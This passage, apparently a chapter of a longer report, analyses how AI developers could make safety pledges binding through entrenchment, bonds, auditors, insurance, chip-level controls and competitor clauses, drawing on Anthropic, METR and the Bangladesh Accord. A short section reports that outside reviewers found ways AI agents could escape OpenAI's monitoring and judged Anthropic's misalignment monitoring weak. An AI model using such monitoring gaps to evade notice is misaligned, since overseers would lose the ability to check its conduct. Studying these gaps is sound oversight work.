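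Anthropic's trust is too young to show how such structures behave over decades, but Denmark has much more experience with them. Foundations own controlling stakes in many of its largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. A founder who gives a company to an industrial foundation cannot take it back, and the foundation's board needs approval from public authorities to change its charter. These foundations are therefore harder to change than Anthropic's trust, and a state supervisor oversees them.

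Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. He first compared them with others among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that they performed at least as well. Economists had reason to expect them to do worse, since a foundation has no owners who gain from pushing managers to do better. In 2018 Thomsen and three colleagues used a larger Danish sample to test whether foundations are unusually patient owners. They found that foundation-owned firms replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. The most quoted figure from this research is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

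Some of this gap probably comes from selection, because founders rarely set up a foundation to own a failing business. Of 100 new companies, say 20 survive for 15 years and 10 survive for 40. If founders donate only companies that have already lasted 15 years, half of the donated companies will reach 40 even if foundations make no difference. A comparison that ignored age at donation would show 40-year survival of 50% for donated companies and 10% for all new companies. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing firms of similar age, size and industry, but they can't easily measure how confident a founder was in the company's future.

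Foundation-owned companies also survive partly because foundations are often reluctant or forbidden to sell them, and a company can disappear from the statistics when a competitor buys it.

Investors in companies with entrenched founders have also done well in the United States. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The same caution applies, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept fewer votes.

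The evidence makes it hard to argue that insulating a company from investors ruins it, but it does not show that insulated owners keep expensive promises. A Danish foundation usually wants its company to be profitable, because profits keep the company going and fund the foundation's grants. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation forced out the company's chair and six other directors because it wanted faster changes after the company lost ground to a competitor. Profit and mission conflict much more at an AI developer, which is why Fried and Reiter, as summarised in Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, think that neither Novo Nordisk nor Hershey, the chocolate maker controlled by a trust, should reassure anyone about OpenAI.

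### Does entrenchment lock in mistakes?

A promise that is hard to change is also hard to correct, which can be expensive. In 2002, for example, the trust that controls Hershey and funds a school for children in need decided to sell its stake and diversify its investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the company's home town, and the trust abandoned the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated from share price movements that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. Their estimate excludes any benefit to the town from keeping the company, but the trust's beneficiaries clearly bore a cost.

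Fried adds that entrenched guardians can damage their own cause. After Ben & Jerry's directors took a stand on Israel, the local licensee ended up with permanent rights to sell there, and most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman lost their own seats. In Fried's words, the OpenAI directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". However, both boards failed because somebody else controlled the assets or the staff. This is a reason to give guardians powers that match their responsibilities, or none, but it is weak evidence about whether a company should entrench a rule.

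Anthropic's policy is better evidence on that question. The 2023 version set testing intervals that the company later said were too short for good tests. If changing the interval had needed 85% of the votes, Anthropic might have had to choose between rushing the tests and breaching its certificate. Most changes across the policy's nine versions concerned details like this, which nobody should entrench. The promise to pause was a single commitment, so Anthropic could have entrenched it and left the testing schedule to the board.

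A company can also slow down a change without preventing it. Suppose a developer must wait six months before it can weaken a pledge. If the change corrects a real mistake, the wait costs the public 5. If the change is a retreat under pressure from rivals, the wait saves the public 10. Let *e* be the proportion of changes that correct real mistakes. On average, the wait is worthwhile when

10(1 − e) > 5e,

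which holds as long as *e* is below two-thirds. An independent body with the power to waive the delay for genuine corrections would improve the result, provided it could recognise them.

The numbers depend on what a mistaken pause would do. Defenders of entrenchment can reply that a company can end an unnecessary pause, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied its weights. Anthropic's side answers that a pause's effects may also be irreversible if a less careful rival uses the time to take a permanent lead. Both risks matter, and together they favour entrenching a few rules about who decides and how quickly a rule can change, while leaving tests and safeguards easy to update.

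### The four tests

Under Anthropic's present structure, the sample pledge would be only slightly safer in the company's safety policy than in a blog post. It would be much stronger in the certificate of incorporation, with an additional sentence:

> "No amendment, merger or other transaction may weaken this article without the consent of the Class T share and two-thirds of all other votes."

This version does very well on the first test, because the founders would need both the trust's agreement and about a third of the Class A votes, and no group could act alone. But whoever can replace the trustees can obtain their consent, so the protection would be only as good as the rules for replacing them. A careful developer would therefore make the trust agreement public and require the same vote to change it.

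Entrenchment does little on the second test, because making a promise harder to change doesn't help anyone detect a breach. Trustees may learn more than the public does, and they can comment publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), for example, closes with a commentary by the trust. The trustees could use an annual commentary to embarrass the company over a past release, but they would depend on management to tell them about the next release.

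The third test depends on where the pledge is written. If it were only in the safety policy, the trust could replace directors who ignored it, but nobody could sue. If it were in the certificate, a stockholder could probably ask a Delaware court to stop a release that broke it. Since the listing, a safety organisation could become a stockholder by buying one share, whereas investors need $2 million of stock to sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty.

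A breach of the certificate would carry no fine, but a court could order the company to hold the model back. Directors who knowingly broke the rule might also have to pay damages themselves, since Delaware lets companies excuse directors for carelessness but not for deliberate violations. Both remedies work best before a release. The trust could dismiss the directors responsible afterwards, but the model would already be in use.

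## Outside guarantors: auditors, bonds, insurers and parties with a right to sue

Trustees and stockholders who could enforce an entrenched pledge would still get most of their information from the developer's managers, and might get it too late. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. An auditor can detect breaches, a bond or an insurance policy puts money at stake, and a union or other named party can have the right to take the developer to arbitration. These safeguards work best together, because an auditor without a remedy can only report a breach, and a bond won't deter breaches if nobody detects them.

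### How large a bond must be

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared business guarantees to the hostages that rulers once handed over to secure a treaty. Suppose a supplier could serve a customer most cheaply by buying specialised equipment, which would be useless if the customer cancelled. If the customer puts up something it will lose by cancelling, the supplier can safely buy the equipment and charge less, so the customer gains by making itself vulnerable.

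Williamson also considered that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it. He wrote that a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the ugly one as the hostage, since her captor will be less inclined to keep her. For a safety bond, this suggests that whoever decides whether the developer broke its pledge should not receive the forfeited money.

Suppose a developer gains *g* by breaking its pledge. With probability *q* someone detects the breach, and the developer then forfeits a bond *B* and loses trust worth *L*. Breaking the pledge doesn't pay if

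q(B + L) ≥ g, which means B ≥ g/q − L.

In the earlier reputation example, trust worth 18 could not outweigh a temptation of 25. A bond can make up the difference, but how large it must be depends heavily on *q*.

| Chance that someone detects the breach | Bond needed when g = 25 and L = 18 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.8 | about 13 |
| 1 | 7 |

Better auditing can replace much of the bond because it makes a developer that breaks its commitment more likely to lose both trust and the bond. When the probability of detection, *q*, rises from 0.5 to 1, the expected loss of trust doubles from 9 to 18 and each dollar of bond deters twice as much, so the required bond falls from 32 to 7. If tying up money costs the developer 5% a year, the larger bond costs 1.6 a year and the smaller one 0.35, so it would be worth paying an auditor up to 1.25 a year to make detection certain.

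Auditors can also accuse a developer wrongly. If an honest developer has a 5% chance of forfeiting its bond by mistake, the gain from honesty shrinks and the condition becomes (q − 0.05)(B + L) ≥ g. At q = 0.5, the bond then has to be about 38. The honest developer would lose an average of about 2.8 in money and trust, which might deter it from making the pledge.

If a bond covers only breaches, the developer can avoid forfeiting it by amending the pledge first. In the earlier example, the developer lost 4.5 in trust by amending the pledge openly. Everyone can see an open amendment, so *q* is 1, but deterring it would still take a bond of 25 − 4.5 = 20.5.

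Private bonds have a legal weakness too. American courts generally won't enforce a term, including in a bond, that makes one side pay far more than the other could have expected to lose. A developer that skipped an assessment and released a harmless model could argue that nobody had lost anything, so forfeiting the bond would be an unlawful penalty. A legislature can avoid this problem by making the bond a legal requirement. Since 1977, for example, US law has required coal companies to post a bond before they mine, and regulators can use the money to restore the land if a company doesn't.

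### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building on behalf of Western buyers but hadn't checked its structure. Within three weeks, large clothing companies including H&M and Inditex had agreed to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the Accord covered over 1,600 factories with about two million workers.

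Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed as parties alongside Bangladeshi unions. The companies were therefore making promises to someone who could hold them to their word. They bound themselves for five years to these main terms:

1. Independent engineers would inspect the factories and publish what they found.
2. Companies would require their suppliers to make repairs by set deadlines, and would agree prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable.
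3. They would stop buying from a factory that refused.
4. Each company would pay towards the inspections according to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year.
5. A committee with equal numbers from companies and unions, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, would hear disputes. Either side could appeal to an arbitrator, whose award a court could enforce.

By October 2014 the engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, such as locked exits and overloaded columns. They judged 17 buildings unsafe enough to need immediate evacuation. Most factories missed their repair deadlines, but by the end of the first five years the factories had together corrected about 85% of the problems found in the initial inspections.

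In 2016 the unions used their right to arbitration against two fashion companies, which the confidentiality rules kept anonymous. They alleged that the companies had failed to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and to make the repairs affordable. The companies argued that the tribunal shouldn't hear the claims, but in September 2017 it allowed the claims to proceed. Both companies settled within about four months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund that supported workers.

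Walmart, Gap and other North American companies declined to join and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its members paid for inspections and accepted some obligations to one another. But they could leave, and unions had no right to enforce anything against them, so critics called the Alliance non-binding. Yet when it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs.

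The repair rates therefore don't show that binding terms made factories safer. The Alliance used similar engineering standards and shared many factories with the Accord, so it may have benefited from the Accord's pressure, and each group measured its own progress. The arbitrations are better evidence of what a binding promise adds when a company falls short. The unions won money for repairs from a company that would otherwise have risked only bad publicity.

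The Accord was easier to keep than a pledge to hold back an AI model. Even the largest companies paid no more than $500,000 a year for inspections, and they did not have to stop selling clothes. Engineers could see whether a factory had installed a fire door. The unions had members in the factories and a permanent reason to care, whereas the people a dangerous model might harm have no organisation. Despite these advantages, the Accord depended on local politics, and in 2020 it handed its inspections in Bangladesh to a council that included factory owners.

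An AI developer could still copy the main idea by signing its pledge with an employees' association or a safety organisation. Under American contract law, it could instead sign with an assessor and name such a body as an intended beneficiary, which would give that body its own right to sue. The contract should require the beneficiary's consent to any change in the pledge. Otherwise, the developer and the assessor could usually agree to drop the pledge before the beneficiary had accepted or relied on it.

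### Outside review of Anthropic

Anthropic already gives outsiders a formal role in checking its claims, though not in approving its models. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in July 2026, an external reviewer receives a nearly complete version of Anthropic's risk report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving theirs. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the public version leaves out too much. The reviewer can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

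A review is compulsory only if two conditions are met. Anthropic must conclude that a model covered by the report has crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the report's public version must omit so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can declare that the second condition has been met. Since late April, it can also request a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewer. Before that, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) only required the company to consult the trust about reviewers.

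Anthropic's policy gives reviewers no power to stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report before it goes to the board, and the models it covers are usually already on sale. The sample pledge is much stricter because it makes the developer wait for the assessor's signature. Anthropic also promises to have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That is closer to auditing a promise, but the check doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were safe.

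METR, the independent evaluator, has shown that reviewers will disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That conclusion doesn't mean the risk is high, but a reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would have avoided stating it.

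In October, METR reviewed what Anthropic's August report said about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

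Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Its power to veto still made the review less informative, because readers can't know how many reviews a company has suppressed.

Anthropic gave up the veto for a closer arrangement that it announced on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic can still require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides which information belongs in those categories.

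METR's first major report under closer access was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable because a reviewer that helped rivals catch up would make the race worse. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

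A reviewer with access can also notice when what a company publishes differs in tone from what it believes. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Even so small a gap matters because Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's findings appeared on 5 November, five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

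Other developers also let in outside reviewers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Separately, that summer, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its agents. They found several ways an agent could escape notice. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, although METR had no power to make it do so.

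### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on the company it checks may see a breach and not report it. In August 2012, an Italian firm certified that a clothing factory in Karachi met an international standard for working conditions, including safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, suggests a remedy, based on an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers randomly selected half of the plants, assigned their auditors by lot, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report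 falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and pays some of them. In September 2026 it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or must report. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither was available yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support this work.

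Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, so it is less dependent on them than a small specialist firm would be. But the people who run its evaluation business may depend on those fees, and Accenture also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whose tool it uses widely.

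METR relies mainly on donations, but AI companies have given it free use of their models. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that METR wouldn't meet the independence standard required of accountants, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it.

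METR's published disagreements are good evidence against the first charge, at least so far. The other two are harder to answer. An evaluator that can lose its access next year has a reason to save its harshest criticism for the worst cases, and six people can't check everything at a company of Anthropic's size. If capture halved the chance that a given breach was discovered, the bond in the earlier example would have to rise from 7 to 32. A central fund that assigned evaluators at random would be much cheaper than raising the bond, although few organisations may have the expertise to take part.

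### A promise made before the money arrives

Developers may accept expensive terms more readily while the expense seems remote. This is the idea behind *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. A company that signed the clause would commit to giving away part of its profits if AI ever made them enormous relative to the world economy.

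In the report's illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and the company makes $2 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last trillion, for a total of $209 billion. If its directors thought there was a 1% chance of this when they signed, the expected gift would be about $2.1 billion.

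The report includes a legal analysis, which most proposals for voluntary commitments lack. Stockholders might object that directors have no right to promise away so much money. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that American law should allow it, because courts give directors wide discretion over corporate gifts and the company immediately gains goodwill, an advantage in recruitment and better relations with governments. This argument is strongest when the company signs the clause. A board that later owed $209 billion would have a strong incentive to avoid paying, for example by moving profits to another company in the same group, so the clause would have to cover affiliates and give somebody a right to sue.

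No leading developer has publicly signed such a clause. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns had a similar purpose, but the company removed it in 2025, before it had reduced anyone's returns.

A company could release a dangerous model and still honour the clause, because it covers money, not caution. The clause could still help a safety pledge by making it less profitable to win. If the gain from a breach fell in the 20% bracket, a private gain of 25 would become 20, and the bond needed at *q* = 0.5 would drop from 32 to 22.

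### Insurance, insolvency and harms too large to pay for

An insurer pays when harm occurs, whether or not the developer has broken a promise. If the premium never changes, insurance may make the developer less careful. Insurance strengthens a pledge when the insurer checks whether the developer is keeping it and sets the premium accordingly. Suppose a year's cover costs 1 unit if an assessor has confirmed the developer's safeguards and 4 units otherwise. A developer that skips the assessment then pays 3 units more each year, even if no accident happens.

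Insurers already sell cover for ordinary failures of AI products, such as a chatbot giving customers false information, but cover for catastrophes is more limited. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another of its sources gave a much lower figure. Even $300 million is less than a third of the minimum property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. Several large American insurers asked regulators that autumn to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, partly because one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

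The nuclear industry has a partial solution. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires the operator of a US nuclear power plant to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, or about $16 billion in total. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. But the Act limits what owners must pay, leaving victims or taxpayers to cover the rest. A pool of five or six AI developers would raise much less unless each contributed billions.

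Courts can't collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, while the developer can still pay.

A bond avoids part of this difficulty because it punishes the breach and doesn't have to match the harm. If releasing a model early would gain a developer $3 billion and risk $1 trillion of damage, a bond slightly above $3 billion would deter a self-interested developer that was certain to be caught, but it would cover almost none of the victims' losses. If the developer believed that winning the race was worth 500 in the units used above, the bond would have to be 482 even with perfect detection. Few companies could raise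 that, so when a developer is this strongly tempted to break its pledge, someone else needs to be able to physically or legally prevent the release.

The bond must also be out of the company's reach. Some American states let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up costs on the strength of their balance sheets. When Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of these "self-bonds". Cash or government debt held by a bank would be safer. A developer short of cash could put its own shares in escrow. If a breach made the company more valuable, the forfeited shares would be worth more too. But they would be worthless after a disaster that ruined the company.

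### Rules built into chips

None of these guarantors makes it physically impossible for a developer to break its word. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could. The report, commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is mainly about agreements between states, but the same design could serve a company's pledge.

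Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee" processor that could inspect everything going in and out. This processor could sign statements about how someone had used the chip, for example that a training run stayed below a set amount of computing, without revealing anything else. It could also block forbidden jobs. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

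For the sample pledge, the processor could keep a model's weights encrypted and unlock them for public use only with the assessor's digital signature. A chip can reliably check a signature but is much less reliable at detecting whether a model has crossed T, which is another advantage of a pledge that depends on what an assessor signs. Petrie and colleagues consider tests of ability within the hardware, but they say that stopping a developer from training its model to do badly on them is a very difficult open problem. A simpler rule could lock every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing.

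Someone also has to be able to correct the rules. In the proposal, chips might stop working unless their software is updated every three months, and the power to write the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a group of states or anyone in between. A developer that owns the chips and holds this power can remove its own pledge. Giving the power to others would transfer a residual control right, in Hart's sense, to parties who could then shut down a data centre by mistake or for leverage.

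Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the design could work, but expected early versions to compromise on security. Existing AI chips can encrypt data while processing it and let a remote user verify which software they are running. The full system would also need enclosures that could resist tampering by a state's engineers and a supply chain that every party trusted.

### What exists and what doesn't

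| Guarantor | In use by December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Reviewers at several developers, some with access like an employee's | A reviewer whose approval a developer must have before release, and pooled funding |
| Bond or escrow | Bonds in coal mining and other industries | A bond behind any leading developer's safety pledge |
| Insurer | Cover for ordinary AI failures | Cover large enough for a catastrophe |
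| Windfall Clause | A legal analysis and a model schedule | A signature from a leading developer |
| Party with a right to enforce | Unions under the Bangladesh Accord | An equivalent body for AI safety |
| Hardware | Encryption and proof of software on some chips | Sealed chips that enforce a pledge |

### The four tests

Suppose a developer signs a five-year contract with a safety organisation and an association of its own employees, and the contract contains the sample pledge. The developer deposits a bond with a bank, and an independent fund chooses and pays the assessor.

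On the first test, the developer could not change the pledge without both bodies' consent. The bodies might consent too easily if they relied on the developer for money or jobs, so the contract should require a public explanation and a six-month delay for any change that weakens the pledge.

The assessor helps with the second test more than any device considered so far, provided it works inside the company and can report a breach without the developer's permission. It could then learn of a planned release before the public did. It would lose most of this advantage if the developer could redact its report or end its access.

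On the third test, both bodies could go to arbitration without proving a personal loss. The Accord's cases took well over a year, which would be too slow to stop a release planned for next week. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, however, an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days, so the contract could require 30 days' notice of any release above T. The developer might still ignore the order until a court enforced it.

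The cost of a breach would depend on the size of the bond. If the model would earn $1 billion a month and an assessment takes three months, releasing it early gains the developer about $3 billion. Assuming that a breach is certain to be detected and ignoring any harm to the developer's reputation, the bond must be at least that large to deter one. That is 3,000 times California's maximum fine for a violation. The bond should also rise with the developer's revenue, because a sum that deters a breach in the first year of the contract may be too small by the fifth.

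## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A bond of $3 billion might keep one developer from releasing a model early, but it would not restrain a rival that had promised nothing. If the rival released a similar model the next day, the careful developer would lose customers and the public might be hardly any safer. Some developers have therefore adopted competitor clauses, which loosen or tighten a safety promise according to what rival developers do.

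### A lone pause and a joint one

Suppose two developers each have a finished model above T and must decide whether to pause for an assessment. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one developer, counting both its profits and its concern about accidents. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 6 | 0 |
| **Developer releases** | 8 or 4 | 2 |

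If releasing alone is worth 8, the two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get 2, though both would have got 6 by pausing. A developer that promises to pause regardless gets 0, while its rival releases and gets 8. Exchanging promises doesn't help unless breaking one carries a large enough penalty. A penalty above 2 would make pausing the best response to a rival that pauses.

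If releasing alone is worth only 4, perhaps because it would alarm customers and regulators, the developers are in an assurance game. Each prefers to pause if the other does, and would release only if it feared pausing alone. If a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 6*q* on average and releasing is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so it should pause when *q* is above one half. In this game the developers need evidence about each other more than penalties. One developer could even pause first, because a rival that saw the pause would gain by joining it.

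Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause fit the prisoner's dilemma, while the pause in releases that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November makes more sense in an assurance game. If other developers slow down too, that will be some evidence that the industry is closer to an assurance game.

### A simulated race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used a simulation to explore when safe conduct would spread among competing developers. Pairs of simulated developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves faster, at speed *s*, but a disaster may wipe out its winnings.

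When the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. Below 1 − 1/*s*, both developers are unsafe, and both earn more than if they were both safe. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), they tend to be safe without any outside pressure. In between, they tend to be unsafe, even though both would earn more if both were safe. With *s* = 1.5, this middle range is 33% to 78%.

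The middle zone contains both of the games described above. With the paper's main settings, a developer facing a safe rival earns an average of 51 per round by being safe. If the probability of disaster is 50%, it would earn 76 by being unsafe, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the probability is 70%, it would earn only 46 by being unsafe, so the race is an assurance game.

Han and colleagues then let developers offer to commit to safety before the race. A commitment took effect only if both sides made it. The researchers compared five strategies.

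| Strategy | Commits? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Committed, without punishing | Yes | Safe if the rival also commits, otherwise unsafe |
| Committed, and punishing | Yes | The same, but also punishes a rival that breaks its commitment |
| Cheating | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Openly unsafe | No | Always unsafe |
| Independently safe | No | Always safe |

Under peer punishment, a developer slows down a rival that cheated but also loses some speed. Under institutional punishment, an outside body slows the cheater, so the model no longer includes the punishing strategy. The population has 100 developers, who tend to copy whichever strategies do better and occasionally try another.

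With peer punishment, openly unsafe developers dominated when the risk of disaster was low, punishers dominated in the lower part of the middle range of risk, and independently safe developers dominated at higher risks. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern of safe and unsafe conduct when an institution did the punishing. Cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Safe conduct spread because committed developers took precautions only with rivals that had also committed, so refusing to commit gave a developer no advantage over them. A competitor clause is meant to have the same effect.

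The model's conditions would be hard to meet. Everyone in it knows who has committed and who has cheated. In the main settings, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and nobody except perhaps a government could slow an AI developer that much. The model also counts only the developers' own losses, so it treats unsafe development with a 30% chance of disaster as socially desirable, which would be absurd if the disaster were a pandemic. The model is useful for showing how conditional commitments can spread, but it's a poor guide to how much risk to allow.

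### Anthropic's three conditional commitments

Appendix A of Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence that triggers it | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can |
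| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it for comparable effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

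Anthropic may already meet half of the first condition, since it told investors in November that it had reached the threshold, based on models it expected to build. The other half requires evidence of what its competitors lack. Developers keep their best models secret for months, so a rival's silence might mean that it is far behind or about to launch. The commitment is also easier to end than to trigger, because Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead, but the duty ends when it no longer believes the lead is significant.

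The second commitment can fail to apply even if every competitor is careful. Suppose there are five competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to prove its safety to Anthropic. The chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. One secretive developer is enough to prevent the commitment from applying. Anthropic also contributes to this problem. It redacted much of METR's evidence about its research because the details could help competitors, but a rival with a similar clause would need some of that evidence to know whether its own commitment applied.

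The third requires Anthropic to learn how well a competitor's safeguard works and what it costs. Anthropic could copy a published filter, but a competitor has good reason to hide the details of its security from everyone.

There is a large gap between the first two scenarios. Neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay if a competitor is close behind and hasn't shown that its models are safe, which is when people most wanted a promise to pause. If two developers adopted the same clauses and neither could see the other's internal work, both could go ahead without breaking their commitments.

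Anthropic concedes in its policy that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. When it relies heavily on competitors' conduct to justify going ahead despite high industry-wide risk, it must report how its safeguards compare with theirs, what the benefits are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competitors' conduct as an excuse, though it still decides whether the rules apply.

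### The White House accord

The main American competitors all signed the accord of 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.

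The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

At first the accord had no dates. Stan sets out the timetable that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on in December. By then, SpaceX was listed in place of xAI.

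| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying |

Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, which makes this pledge clearer than most. But the six companies set no date for the auditors to finish and did not promise to hold back a model that fails an audit. The accord does not commit them to a joint pause, and no company's duties depend on whether the others comply.

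If the accord's auditors used common standards and shared their conclusions, each company would have some of the evidence about its rivals that Anthropic's clauses require. Under the accord, though, each company's auditors report to its own board. The task force has asked for more openness about accidents and warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it didn't attach a penalty to that warning.

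### Agreed limits on capability

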